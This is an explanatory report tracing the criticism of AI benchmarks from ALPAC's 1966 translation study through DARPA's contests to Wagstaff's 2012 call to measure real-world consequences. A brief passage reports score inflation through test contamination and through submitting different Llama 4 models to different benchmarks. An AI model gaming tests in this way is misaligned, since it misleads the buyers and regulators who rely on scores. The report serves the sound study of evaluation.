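# What AI Evaluations Should Measure: The History of a Criticism and the Proposals for Reform

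## What a benchmark measures and what its critics dispute

Developers, buyers and regulators judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, the same for every system, with a rule for scoring the results. Critics object that these scores do not show how a system affects the people who use it or are subject to its decisions. They argue that the aim of evaluation has to change as well as its technique.

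Benchmarking is one form of evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. This definition covers a multiple-choice exam, an attempt to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, and a study of whether office workers get more done with an AI assistant. The exam is by far the most common of the three.

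### How a benchmark works

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which argues against benchmarks of "general" ability, offers a widely cited definition of a benchmark. It defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that represents one or more tasks or abilities and that a community of researchers uses as a shared way to compare methods. Under this definition, a set of test questions that only one person uses is not yet a benchmark.

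A benchmark starts with test items, such as photographs, exam questions, or programming problems. Each item usually comes with a reference answer, often called the "ground truth". The evaluator runs the system on every item, compares the outputs with the reference answers, and applies the metric, which is the rule that turns those comparisons into one number. If a system gets 870 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right and the metric is accuracy, it scores 87%. A leaderboard ranks systems by score, and the top system is called the "state of the art" for that task.

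Every benchmark needs a way to decide what counts as correct. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by researchers at Meta for documenting evaluations, lists the usual sources of reference answers. Experts or crowd workers can write them, though annotators disagree with one another. For code, the evaluator can run the program to see whether it works. Some benchmark builders have a strong model generate the answers, which is cheap but somewhat circular. When there is no single right answer, as with an essay, a specialist, a crowd worker or another language model grades the output.

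Benchmarks make AI systems comparable by giving them all the same questions and marking them the same way. Differences in scores should then come from the systems themselves, and anyone can follow progress from year to year. But fixing these conditions also makes the tests artificial. According to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks for generative AI consist of independent pairs of one query and one response. They don't include people who read the response and might misunderstand it or act on it.

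### Who relies on the scores

Bordes and colleagues distinguish four uses of evaluation. Engineers evaluate during development to find out quickly what went wrong, so they care more about detailed errors than about the absolute score. Buyers evaluate to choose a model for a particular job, so they need test tasks that resemble the job. Operators and regulators must decide whether a system is ready for deployment, and for them a rare but serious failure can matter more than the average. Researchers want to know what models can and cannot do in general, so they care most about whether a test measures the ability it is named after. One evaluation may have to serve several of these users, whose needs conflict. For example, a fast diagnostic that suits an engineer does little to help a regulator worried about one failure in 100,000.

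Journalists use the scores too. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a March 2023 Forbes report that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, had beaten 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar exam.

Few of these people choose the tests. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) points out that many organisations that adopt AI have no evaluation staff and fall back on ready-made tests not designed for the questions they care about most. Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the problem. Burden and colleagues observe that developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release, while adopters use the same term for testing whether it can automate a task in their office. The European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses.

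### Faults in the instrument

Much of the criticism of benchmarks is that they do a poor job of measuring what they are supposed to measure. The clearest example is what researchers call contamination, where the test questions and answers end up in a model's training data and the model can score well from memory. Developers can also inflate a product's scores without any leak. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind the company's Llama 4 models used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

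Noise is another fault. A reliable instrument gives similar results when it measures the same thing twice. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brought measurement theory from the social sciences into the study of computer systems, retells the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a bigger change than teachers make in a year.

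The hardest fault to detect is poor construct validity. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, teaching skill or "reasoning". Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. It has received little attention in AI, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

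Testers cannot measure constructs directly, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure. Proxies can introduce errors that matter to people. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a firm that measures "employee quality" by past salary, which builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into its idea of quality. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues make a similar point about courts in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022). A model that predicts re-arrest accurately may predict crime poorly, since arrest rates differ by race even for offences that people of different races commit at about the same rate.

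*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the standard checks for construct validity: whether the test covers the whole construct or only the part that is easy to measure, whether related tests agree with it, and whether the score predicts how the system performs once people use it. No single check is decisive, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a question of degree. The evidence on agreement between AI tests is discouraging. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Gringras in which results barely generalised from one benchmark to another. Branford and Kraft also cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which rested on a contested definition or on none.

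### The wrong objective

Another criticism would apply even to a benchmark with none of these faults. It concerns the evaluation objective, which is what the evaluators set out to learn, as distinct from the instrument they use to learn it. If they set out to learn the wrong thing, even a perfect score leaves the important question unanswered. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes reporting standards under which evaluators would state the objective and the decision that the result will inform.

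CV screening shows the difference. Developers commonly build screening software by training a model to predict which applicants a human recruiter would interview (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024, *Hiring as Exploration*). The obvious test for such a model uses past applications, with the recruiters' decisions as the reference answers. Li and colleagues built a model of this kind from the records of a large American company, which received 88,666 applications for business and data-analysis jobs between 2016 and 2019. Given one applicant the recruiters had interviewed and one they had turned down, the model ranked the interviewed applicant higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

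But the company needed to know whom to interview, since nine in ten interviews ended without a hire. It already knew whom its recruiters would pick. Among the candidates who were interviewed, those with higher scores from the model were no more likely to get the job, and if anything slightly less likely. Li and colleagues trained another model on the company's actual hires. Where the two models disagreed, the company had hired 5 to 8% of the candidates preferred by the model that imitated recruiters, and 17 to 20% of those preferred by the model trained on hires.

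The 77% was a fair estimate of agreement with the recruiters, but 100% would have meant only perfect agreement with people whose choices led to a hire one time in ten.

Li and colleagues tested whether recruiters' preferences made no difference among the applicants who remained because the recruiters had already weeded out the hopeless ones. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so if recruiters could judge applicants well, those who got past a strict recruiter should have been stronger than those who got past a lenient one. The study found that they were no stronger.

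Training on actual hires fixes the company's problem but does nothing for the applicants. Li and colleagues estimate that the hire-trained model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among those interviewed from 9.4% to 4.2%. No accuracy figure for either model shows this drop, and the researchers found it only because they measured the share directly.

The same gap occurs wherever past decisions have shaped the records. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, discuss child-welfare agencies, where a worker must decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs investigation. The worker needs to know $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, the expected outcome without intervention for a child with characteristics $X$. A model trained on the agency's files instead estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, the expected outcome under whatever the agency did at the time. Families who did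 well because they got help look low-risk in those files. A model could predict every recorded outcome correctly and still mark such families as safe to leave alone.

The problem can be fixed by training only on cases where the agency did not intervene. This works if the recorded characteristics capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if some children of every kind went without intervention. Zhang and Coston asked 11 large language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the prediction code. Without a hint, none of the first six models they tried applied the fix in the child-welfare task, and five newer ones applied it in 23% of their responses. In 57% of the newer models' responses, the model acknowledged the problem in the text but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100% of responses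 were correct. The models could do the statistics but did not reliably choose the right quantity to estimate.

### Outputs and consequences

An accuracy score for CV screening does not measure harm, which is a setback to the interests of a person, group or society compared with what would otherwise have happened. That comparison makes harm difficult to measure. An applicant rejected by the model is no worse off because of it if the recruiters would have rejected them anyway. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists several kinds of harm in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024): injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Social impact is a broader term that covers good and bad effects on people, groups, institutions and the environment.

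Schwartz and colleagues classify the effects of an AI system by how far removed they are from it. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs, such as an accurate answer or a toxic sentence. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using the system, such as changes in their behaviour or in the work available to them. On this account, benchmarks measure only first-order effects, such as how often a system gives the right answer, so finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires studying people as they work.

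Testing for bad outputs is still first-order testing. For example, Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. People familiar with the project said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. The skewed output is documented, but nobody outside the company can say whether any woman was denied a job because of it.

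Safety benchmarks have the same limit. One benchmark in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* consists of requests that break a usage policy. A second model marks, yes or no, whether the system under test answered each request to some degree. The benchmark therefore counts answers but does not measure whether anyone could use them to do damage.

### Where the two complaints meet

Writers on evaluation often treat the complaint about the instrument and the complaint about the objective as one. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI ethics with research on AI safety, presents two papers as making the same argument about validity. In one, Eriksson and colleagues observe that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they claim to measure. In the other, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that evaluations that can measure what a model does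 cannot measure its impact on human perception and behaviour. These arguments are different, because a clear definition would answer the first but not the second.

The complaints are easy to confuse because which one applies depends on what someone claims the score shows. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on the bar exam: "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". If a developer presents the exam result as a measure of legal skill, the remark is a complaint about construct validity. If the developer claims only that the model passes bar exams, the measurement may be fine, but a client still needs to know whether people with legal problems end up better or worse off for having used the model.

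Some theorists, including the psychologist Samuel Messick and, following him, Jacobs and Wallach, count the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity, and call this consequential validity. On this view, a test that leads hospitals to buy a harmful product has a validity problem even if its scores are exact. The view has some merit, because scores do change what people build and buy. But it uses the same term for wrong numbers, which call for better test items, and correct but irrelevant numbers, which call for a different study.

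The rest of this report is about the criticism that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. It discusses flaws in how benchmarks measure when they are relevant to that criticism, as they often are. An evaluator who stops using exam questions and tries to measure harm instead still needs a definition of harm, a proxy for it, and evidence that the proxy works, all of which are harder to get than an answer key.

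## 1966 to 1995: how shared benchmarks became the measure of progress

Governments paid for AI research for decades before they had benchmarks to judge it by. In 1964 the U.S. Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, which all sponsored machine translation, had a committee formed to advise them on what to fund. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had no shared test set or leaderboard. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), examined whether anyone needed machine translation, what it cost, how long it took and how well people could read the result.

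### Judging translation by its use

The committee found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Machine translation was also more expensive. The Air Force's machine translation unit, which needed human editors to repair its output, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Outside contractors charged $33, and the bureau charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. The Air Force unit took 109 days on an average document, while the bureau promised 50 pages in 15 days.

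To assess quality, ALPAC drew on a study in which the American Institutes for Research tested people on the same Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, raw machine output, and machine output corrected by an editor. In physics, people who read the raw output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read the human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing cut those gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, editing hardly improved comprehension, which was 25% lower with raw output and 23% lower with edited output. Unlike most later benchmarks, the study measured how well people did with the translations.

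Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC*, a retrospective on the report, that the committee also counted readers' time as a cost. It assumed that people took twice as long to read raw machine output as to read a good human translation. On that assumption, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

ALPAC also printed samples from four current systems next to sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration. The older sentences read better because the demonstrators had picked simple ones. Hutchins considers this comparison unfair to the newer systems, which had to translate unprepared scientific text. He has a point, but the committee was also right that success on hand-picked sentences had told the sponsors very little about ordinary documents. His other objection is harder to answer. The result of an evaluation based on need depends on whose needs the evaluators count,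 and ALPAC considered only the American government's need for Russian documents, ignoring what businesses might want from translation.

The ALPAC report ended most American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, although a few projects survived into the 1970s. ALPAC recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, but its evaluation method suited a buyer deciding what to pay for now. Researchers had no way to prove that a system was improving if it was not yet useful.

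### Research without a yardstick

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder of AI, asked for much less proof. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs DARPA's role from archives and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. It reports that DARPA gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions until the 1980s, and that some of its programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work. It also cites a history commissioned by DARPA, in which managers judged a project by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings of grant holders.

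Researchers complained as well. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote *We Need Better Standards for AI Research* (McCarthy, 1984) for *AI Magazine* as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He blamed part of the trouble on what he called the "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a paper reported only that a computer had done something no computer had done before. Often the author had tried only one sample problem, so readers could suspect that the author had tuned the program to that problem and did not know whether it could solve any other.

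He wanted authors to state what class of problems a program could solve, and referees to try the program themselves. Students could look for simple cases that the program should handle but didn't. He also offered a challenge to anyone who claimed their program understood English. He would give them an alphabetical list of the words in a news story and in a set of questions about it, and would show them the story and the questions only when their system was ready.

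This is close to what researchers now call a held-out test, which uses material the developers have not seen. But McCarthy warned that such challenges were no substitute for scientific criteria. He wanted to know which mechanism made a program work, and gave the example of alpha-beta search, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. A program without it must sometimes examine the square of the number of positions that a program with it examines. This is a fact about game playing in general, and a program's record of wins would not reveal it.

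In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe published what Koch and Peterson call a manifesto on rigorous evaluation. They divided a research project into five stages and gave researchers questions to ask at each:

1. Researchers narrow a topic down to a task and form a rough idea of how a computer might do it. Does the task matter? Does it still represent a wider class of tasks, and what have they simplified away? How will they recognise a solution?
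2. They design a method. Is it better than existing methods, and what does it assume? When it can't find a good solution, does it give a bad one or none at all?
3. They build a program. Have they tuned it to one example? Could they have predicted its performance without building it?
4. They design experiments. Do the test cases show the program's limits as well as its abilities? Should they compare it with another program, or with human experts and novices?
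5. They run the experiments and analyse the results. Did the program perform as they predicted? Where does it fail, and do they understand why it works?

Cohen had learned from a mistake why the comparison belongs in stage four. He had helped to build a program that put together investment portfolios, and the team had a vague plan to check them against an expert's. They realised too late that many different portfolios can be good for the same investor, so a mismatch with the expert's didn't show that the program had chosen badly.

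Performance is a small part of this scheme. Cohen and Howe thought it more useful for other researchers to learn why a method worked and what problems came up. Users come up in only one question, in the last stage, about whether they would find the program easy to understand. Like McCarthy, Cohen and Howe were trying to make AI a better science, and they did not ask how its products would affect people.

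### What researchers reported in 1990

Cohen then checked what researchers were doing in practice. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) classified 150 of the 160 papers from the AAAI's 1990 conference.

| What the paper contained | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one example | 89% |
| Some analysis of the model, algorithm or system | 69% |
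| A description of trials beyond a single example | 42% |
| A demonstration of performance | 30% |
| A hypothesis or prediction | 17% |
| A closer examination of the results | 16% |

Only four papers reported a negative result. Cohen also found that the field had split into two camps. In 104 papers, researchers studied formal models and algorithms, mostly on abstract puzzles or with no example. In 37, they built large systems for more realistic tasks, and only eight papers combined the two approaches. The work on large systems had less evidence behind it. Among papers that described repeated trials on a task, 36% of those on large systems showed how well the program did, compared with 91% of those on models and algorithms.

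One person read and classified all the papers, and nobody checked the judgements, so small differences in these figures mean little. But that person would have had to misjudge a great many papers for the true share to be more than half rather than 30%. The survey had no category for a system's effects on its users.

Evaluations later became more common. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, cites a count of papers at a conference on AI and law, where the share with no evaluation fell from more than 60% in 1987 to 20% in 2011. He concludes that a lack of evaluation is no longer the problem, and that the field should worry about what its evaluations measure.

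### The Common Task Framework

The change began in speech recognition, a field that Pierce, the former ALPAC chairman, had also attacked. In a 1969 letter he compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech research, proposed that research teams compete on the same task and that DARPA measure the results, to show what the agency was getting for its money. This approach became known as the Common Task Framework.

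In speech recognition, such a competition works as follows. The sponsor picks a task, such as transcribing recorded sentences. It gives every team the same recordings with correct transcripts, which they use to build their systems, and keeps other recordings back. Everyone agrees on a metric, typically the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words the speaker said, $S$ the number the system got wrong, $D$ the number it left out and $I$ the number it added. If a system gets one word wrong and leaves out another in a 20-word sentence, its error rate is 10%. The sponsor ranks the teams by how their systems score on recordings it kept back. Under Sears's plan the winner received the grant, but all the teams had to share their methods.

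The held-out recordings deal with McCarthy's suspicion about tuning. Suppose there are $n$ of them, that $x_i$ is a recording and $y_i$ its correct transcript, and that $\ell$ measures how far system $f$ goes wrong on it. The average error on the test,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

is an estimate of $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the error to expect on new recordings. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify this step. The developers must not have used the test recordings to build the system. The recordings must be independent draws from the same source as the new ones. And there must be enough of them. A team that has tuned its system to a few favourite sentences will therefore do badly. But the estimate holds only for more recordings of the same kind.

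Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of shared benchmarks before DARPA adopted them, in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers. DARPA had the money and authority to make the practice normal.

Charles Wayne, another programme manager, organised the first contest in 1987, between two systems. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had written explicit rules for recognising speech. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's system won narrowly, and when DARPA invited five more teams the next year, the statistical approach won easily. Everyone knew the metric was crude, because it counted a trivial word as heavily as a crucial one, but the results settled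 the argument between the two approaches within two years, after debate had failed to.

Funders wanted shared benchmarks because a manager who could not judge a theory of speech could still read a ranking and show superiors that error rates had fallen since the previous year. The framework also gave DARPA control over the research agenda, because the agency chose the problems and decided how to break them into tasks. It could also invite companies to compete with universities. Researchers disliked the loss of independence, and one complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but they took part because money was scarce. Koch and Peterson got much of this story from people who ran the early contests or built the winning system and have reason to remember them fondly, although the rankings themselves don't depend on anyone's memory.

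### The larger task

As early as 1992, the machine-learning researcher Jaime Carbonell objected that his colleagues reported accuracy on standard datasets without regard to performance on any larger external task. Kiri Wagstaff took up his objection twenty years later.

*Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems* (1995), by Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers, turned this kind of objection into a method. Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had long experience of testing document search. The book distinguished a system from its "setup", meaning the system together with the setting in which people use it. It also distinguished intrinsic criteria, which concern the system's own objective, from extrinsic criteria, which concern what the system contributes to the setup.

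*Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of a later talk by Sparck Jones, quotes the book's example of translation. An intrinsic criterion for a translation program is the quality of its output, and an extrinsic one is how easily human editors can correct that output. If evaluators then treat the program and its editors as one setup, an intrinsic criterion is how quickly the setup produces a finished translation, and an extrinsic one is how useful that translation is for some purpose, such as scanning the scientific literature. A contest scored only on the program's output uses only the first of these four criteria, though ALPAC had asked about most of them in 1966.

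An imaginary teaching program shows how much it matters what an evaluator chooses to test. Sparck Jones (1994), in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, describes software called PlanS, which architecture students use to design houses and ask questions in ordinary English. An evaluator could test only the part that handles the English. But a head of department wants to know whether PlanS helps students grasp planning concepts quickly. To find out, the evaluator has to study the students, perhaps by measuring how long they take to produce a design that meets the regulations and has a door to every room. The evaluator also has to allow for their other courses and their experience with computers. Ideally, the study would compare them with similar students who didn't have PlanS. Sparck Jones supposes that this is impractical and uses a notion of attainable speed instead. But without a comparison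 group, nobody can tell how much of the learning is due to PlanS.

In the talk she praised the Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC), a government-run series of document-search contests that grew from about twenty teams to about fifty, for the data they built up and for what the teams learned from one another. But she objected to what such contests assumed. *Automatic language and information processing* (Sparck Jones, 2001) identifies an unstated assumption in the speech contests, that a better score on a component leads to better performance on the whole task. Her counterexample is a search engine for recorded speech. Search engines usually discard word order and small words such as "of" and "the", so many transcription errors make no difference. Once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than the speech recogniser does.

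Document search had a similar problem. When a search returns two relevant documents with almost the same information, the standard measures give full credit for both, although someone who has read the first will learn little from the second. Sparck Jones summed up her advice as "Don't look at the system, look at its role".

In a review of *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, Sharon Walter (1998), a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory, agreed that Sparck Jones and Galliers's alternative method would make the circumstances of an evaluation clear and repeatable. But she thought it evaded the central problem of finding specific criteria for describing and comparing what systems can do. Sparck Jones and Galliers held that no one can meaningfully evaluate a general-purpose language system until it is put to work on a particular task. Walter disagreed, and thought their method could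 help to map such a system's limits and the kinds of task it might suit.

If every setting has its own evaluation, the results mean more to the people in that setting, but a funder can't use them to rank twenty teams. Separate evaluations would also take a great deal of work. TREC already occupied about twelve people full time, even though it left out most of the user's situation.

### Fast progress on a narrower measure

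The contests spread from speech to document search and computer vision, and conferences began to run their own without DARPA. Koch and Peterson report that a record score eventually became nearly a requirement for publication at the main machine-learning conferences. Moritz Hardt, who defends benchmarks, calls this the field's "iron rule". Koch and Peterson argue that for thirty years AI had no way to build on results without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence, and that benchmarking provided one. Anyone could try any method, and others could see from a large jump in the scores that it was worth copying.

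Shared benchmarks also narrowed the idea of progress. Scientists usually weigh several qualities in a piece of work, such as whether it explains anything, how simple it is and how much it costs to run. A benchmark table shows only accuracy. Koch and Peterson point to the learning curve, a graph popular in early machine learning that plots a program's accuracy against the number of examples it learned from. Reviewers who expected such curves gave researchers a reason to build programs that could learn from little data. That reason weakened when tables of accuracy scores largely replaced the curves.

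The two sociologists also connect the preference for accuracy with harm to people outside the field. The most accurate recent systems need huge amounts of electricity and data, and their developers have often collected the data in ways that compromised people's privacy. But the study does not measure how much of this electricity use and data collection would have been avoided if researchers had competed on something other than accuracy.

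To test their account of the narrowing, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five approaches to machine learning. Work on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013, the year after AlexNet, a neural network, won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Work on the other approaches stagnated. Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, since researchers had competed on them for 25 years while several approaches flourished. Koch and Peterson argue that graphics chips and very large datasets had since become available, which neural networks could exploit better than their rivals could, and that technology companies by then had the money to keep making the networks bigger. With accuracy as the measure of success, the safest way for researchers to get published was to improve slightly on the current winner.

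## 2006 to 2012: the first calls to measure consequences

In the early 2000s, machine-learning researchers often presented a new method by showing that it beat older ones by a small margin on standard datasets. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, doubted that many of these gains would hold up in practical use. His paper *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) is about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as borrowers who will or won't repay a loan.

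### Small gains in accuracy

Hand picked ten datasets at random and looked up the best result he could find for each. He compared it with that of linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from 1936 that weights each measurement and adds them up to choose a category. He wanted to know how much of the available improvement the old method already delivered:

$$\frac{m_0 - m_L}{m_0 - m_T}$$

Here $m_0$ is the error rate of a program that puts every case in the most common category, $m_L$ is the old method's error rate, and $m_T$ is the lowest error rate Hand found. On one dataset these were 76%, 8.3% and 1.4%, so the old method achieved 91% of the improvement. Across the ten datasets this share ranged from 85% to 100%.

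Hand argued that the remaining gain often vanishes because the world changes. He used records of 92,258 customers who took out personal loans from a major British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained two classifiers on half of the first 5,000 customers and ran them on later ones. The more elaborate classifier, a decision tree, did better than linear discriminant analysis at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would have been dealing with roughly the 40,000th customer by the time it knew which of the first 5,000 had repaid. It could therefore have started using the tree only as the tree's advantage was disappearing.

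In *Comment* (Friedman, 2006), Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, accepted most of Hand's premises but not his conclusion. On the dataset above, the old method makes nearly six times as many errors as the best one. Friedman pointed out that the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail if its program for reading ZIP codes makes twice as many errors.

Hand conceded the post office example in his *Rejoinder* (2006), and added that a small gain can matter in medical screening too. But he would put little trust in even a tenfold cut in errors, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, where a population changes quickly. He also cited evidence from credit scoring, where a commentator had told him that small gains in accuracy are worth a great deal of money to lenders, who regularly investigate new methods but rarely adopt them.

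Both men had their arithmetic right, but whether 69 fewer errors per 1,000 cases are worth having depends on what an error costs and whether next year's cases will resemble this year's, and an accuracy table shows neither. Hand advised measuring the quantity one cares about, so a firm that wants profit should judge a classifier by profit. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) described a method for comparing classifiers when the costs of errors are not known in advance, as is often the case.

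### The case against routine testing

Four years later, in *Warning*, the Canadian computer scientists Drummond and Japkowicz (2010) compared the field's testing habits to an addiction. They described how a researcher typically runs a new algorithm on many datasets from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), applies a statistical test to the differences in accuracy, and counts the wins and losses. They argued that reviewers are rarely critical enough of papers that follow this procedure.

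Drummond and Japkowicz criticize every step of evaluation. They argue that one number can't capture everything people want from a program. Researchers misread statistical tests as giving the probability that a claim is true. The datasets are a poor sample of the problems people face, and sometimes of the problem they came from. In one UCI dataset on DNA, half of the examples are positive, while in actual DNA the ratio of positives to negatives is about 1 to 20.

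The two of them disagreed about how to fix the problem, so they wrote the paper as a debate. The side they call Revision would keep comparative testing but improve it with more training in statistics and new data from doctors, environmental scientists and others with real problems to solve. The side they call Reform would publish more exploratory work and accept claims that can't be quantified. For example, early researchers cared whether people could understand a classifier, but interest faded partly because there was no way to measure how understandable one was. The Revision side answers that reviewers already have too much to read, and that without numbers the field would waste effort on ideas that don't work.

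Neither side proposes measuring what happens to people who use a program. Reform even warns against giving applications too much influence over the science.

### Wagstaff's survey and her argument about accuracy

Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed measuring consequences in *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012), which she presented to a full session of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Learning algorithms maximise or minimise a quantity called an objective function, and she asked whether the field's own objective function was the best scores on isolated datasets or some concrete effect on the world.

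To find out what they were doing, she surveyed 152 papers from the previous year's conference.

| What the paper contained | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Experiments of some kind | 148 of 152 (97%, misprinted in the paper as 93%) |
| Synthetic data | 57 of 148 (39%) |
| UCI data | 55 of 148 (37%) |
| Only UCI data, synthetic data or both | 34 of 148 (23%) |
| Results interpreted in terms of the field they came from | 1 of 148 (1%) |

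Two of the best-known UCI datasets describe irises and mushrooms. Wagstaff observed that many researchers had competed to classify them, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

She also used the two datasets to argue that the same accuracy can mean different things for different problems. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for classifying irises, but a person deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more. Researchers often reported averages across datasets, which hide this difference. Suppose one method scores 88% on irises and 99% on mushrooms, and another scores 98% on irises and 91% on mushrooms. The second has the higher average, 94.5% against 93.5%, but mislabels nine times as many mushrooms.

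Wagstaff wanted researchers to measure effects directly where they could, such as money, time and effort saved, lives preserved, or quality of life improved. At the very least, she wanted them to explain what a gain in accuracy means for the original problem. She expected the objection that general methods need a general measure. She answered that a method which earned a tyre business an extra $10,000 a year and also spared patients 300 unnecessary operations a year would have shown how widely useful it was. She also suggested that outside experts from the relevant field publish short comments on new methods.

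Wagstaff's example to follow was a system by Warrick and colleagues that detects oxygen deprivation in babies during labour. It caught half of the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false alarm rate of 7.5%. Wagstaff wrote that such intervention "literally saves babies", but the clinical trials were still to come. The published figures were detection rates, which don't measure how many injuries the warnings would prevent.

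### The Impact Challenges

Jaime Carbonell's 1992 list of challenges for the field had included a better chess player. Wagstaff chose hers for their effect on the world:

1. A law or legal decision relies on the result of a machine-learning analysis.
2. A machine-learning system saves $100 million through better decisions.
3. High-quality machine translation averts a conflict between nations.
4. Machine-learning defences cut cybersecurity break-ins by 50%.
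5. A diagnosis or intervention recommended by a machine-learning system saves a human life.
6. A machine-learning system raises one country's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, by 10%.

A system doesn't have to outperform people to meet these challenges. Wagstaff wrote that when a child in the countryside falls ill, the neighbour who runs two miles to fetch the doctor doesn't need to be as fast as an Olympic runner, so long as the doctor arrives in time.

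### Engine designers and finished cars

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher who spent much of his time on computational biology, was "a little peeved" by the talk. In *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (Lawrence, 2012), he wrote that Wagstaff had described a minority of papers and that the simple classification problems she discussed were out of date. He wasn't surprised that 23% of the papers at a methods conference used only standard or artificial data.

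Lawrence compared machine learning to the early days of engine design. A learning algorithm turns data into knowledge that people can act on, much as an engine turns heat into motion. Engineers measure an engine's maximum power on a test rig. The result is informative, but finding out how a family car with that engine will drive takes tests with users. Lawrence saw MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits that Wagstaff had mentioned, as a similar power test. A good score might be necessary for a useful method but not sufficient.

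Lawrence thought it was worth building a complete application to demonstrate a new method. But he argued that designers often know what users need from an algorithm, such as speed, accuracy and low storage, and can work on those without building the rest of the application. He likened Wagstaff to someone who walks into an engine laboratory and shouts at the staff for not producing finished cars. In his view, such a laboratory succeeds if people want its engines, and demand for machine-learning methods was high.

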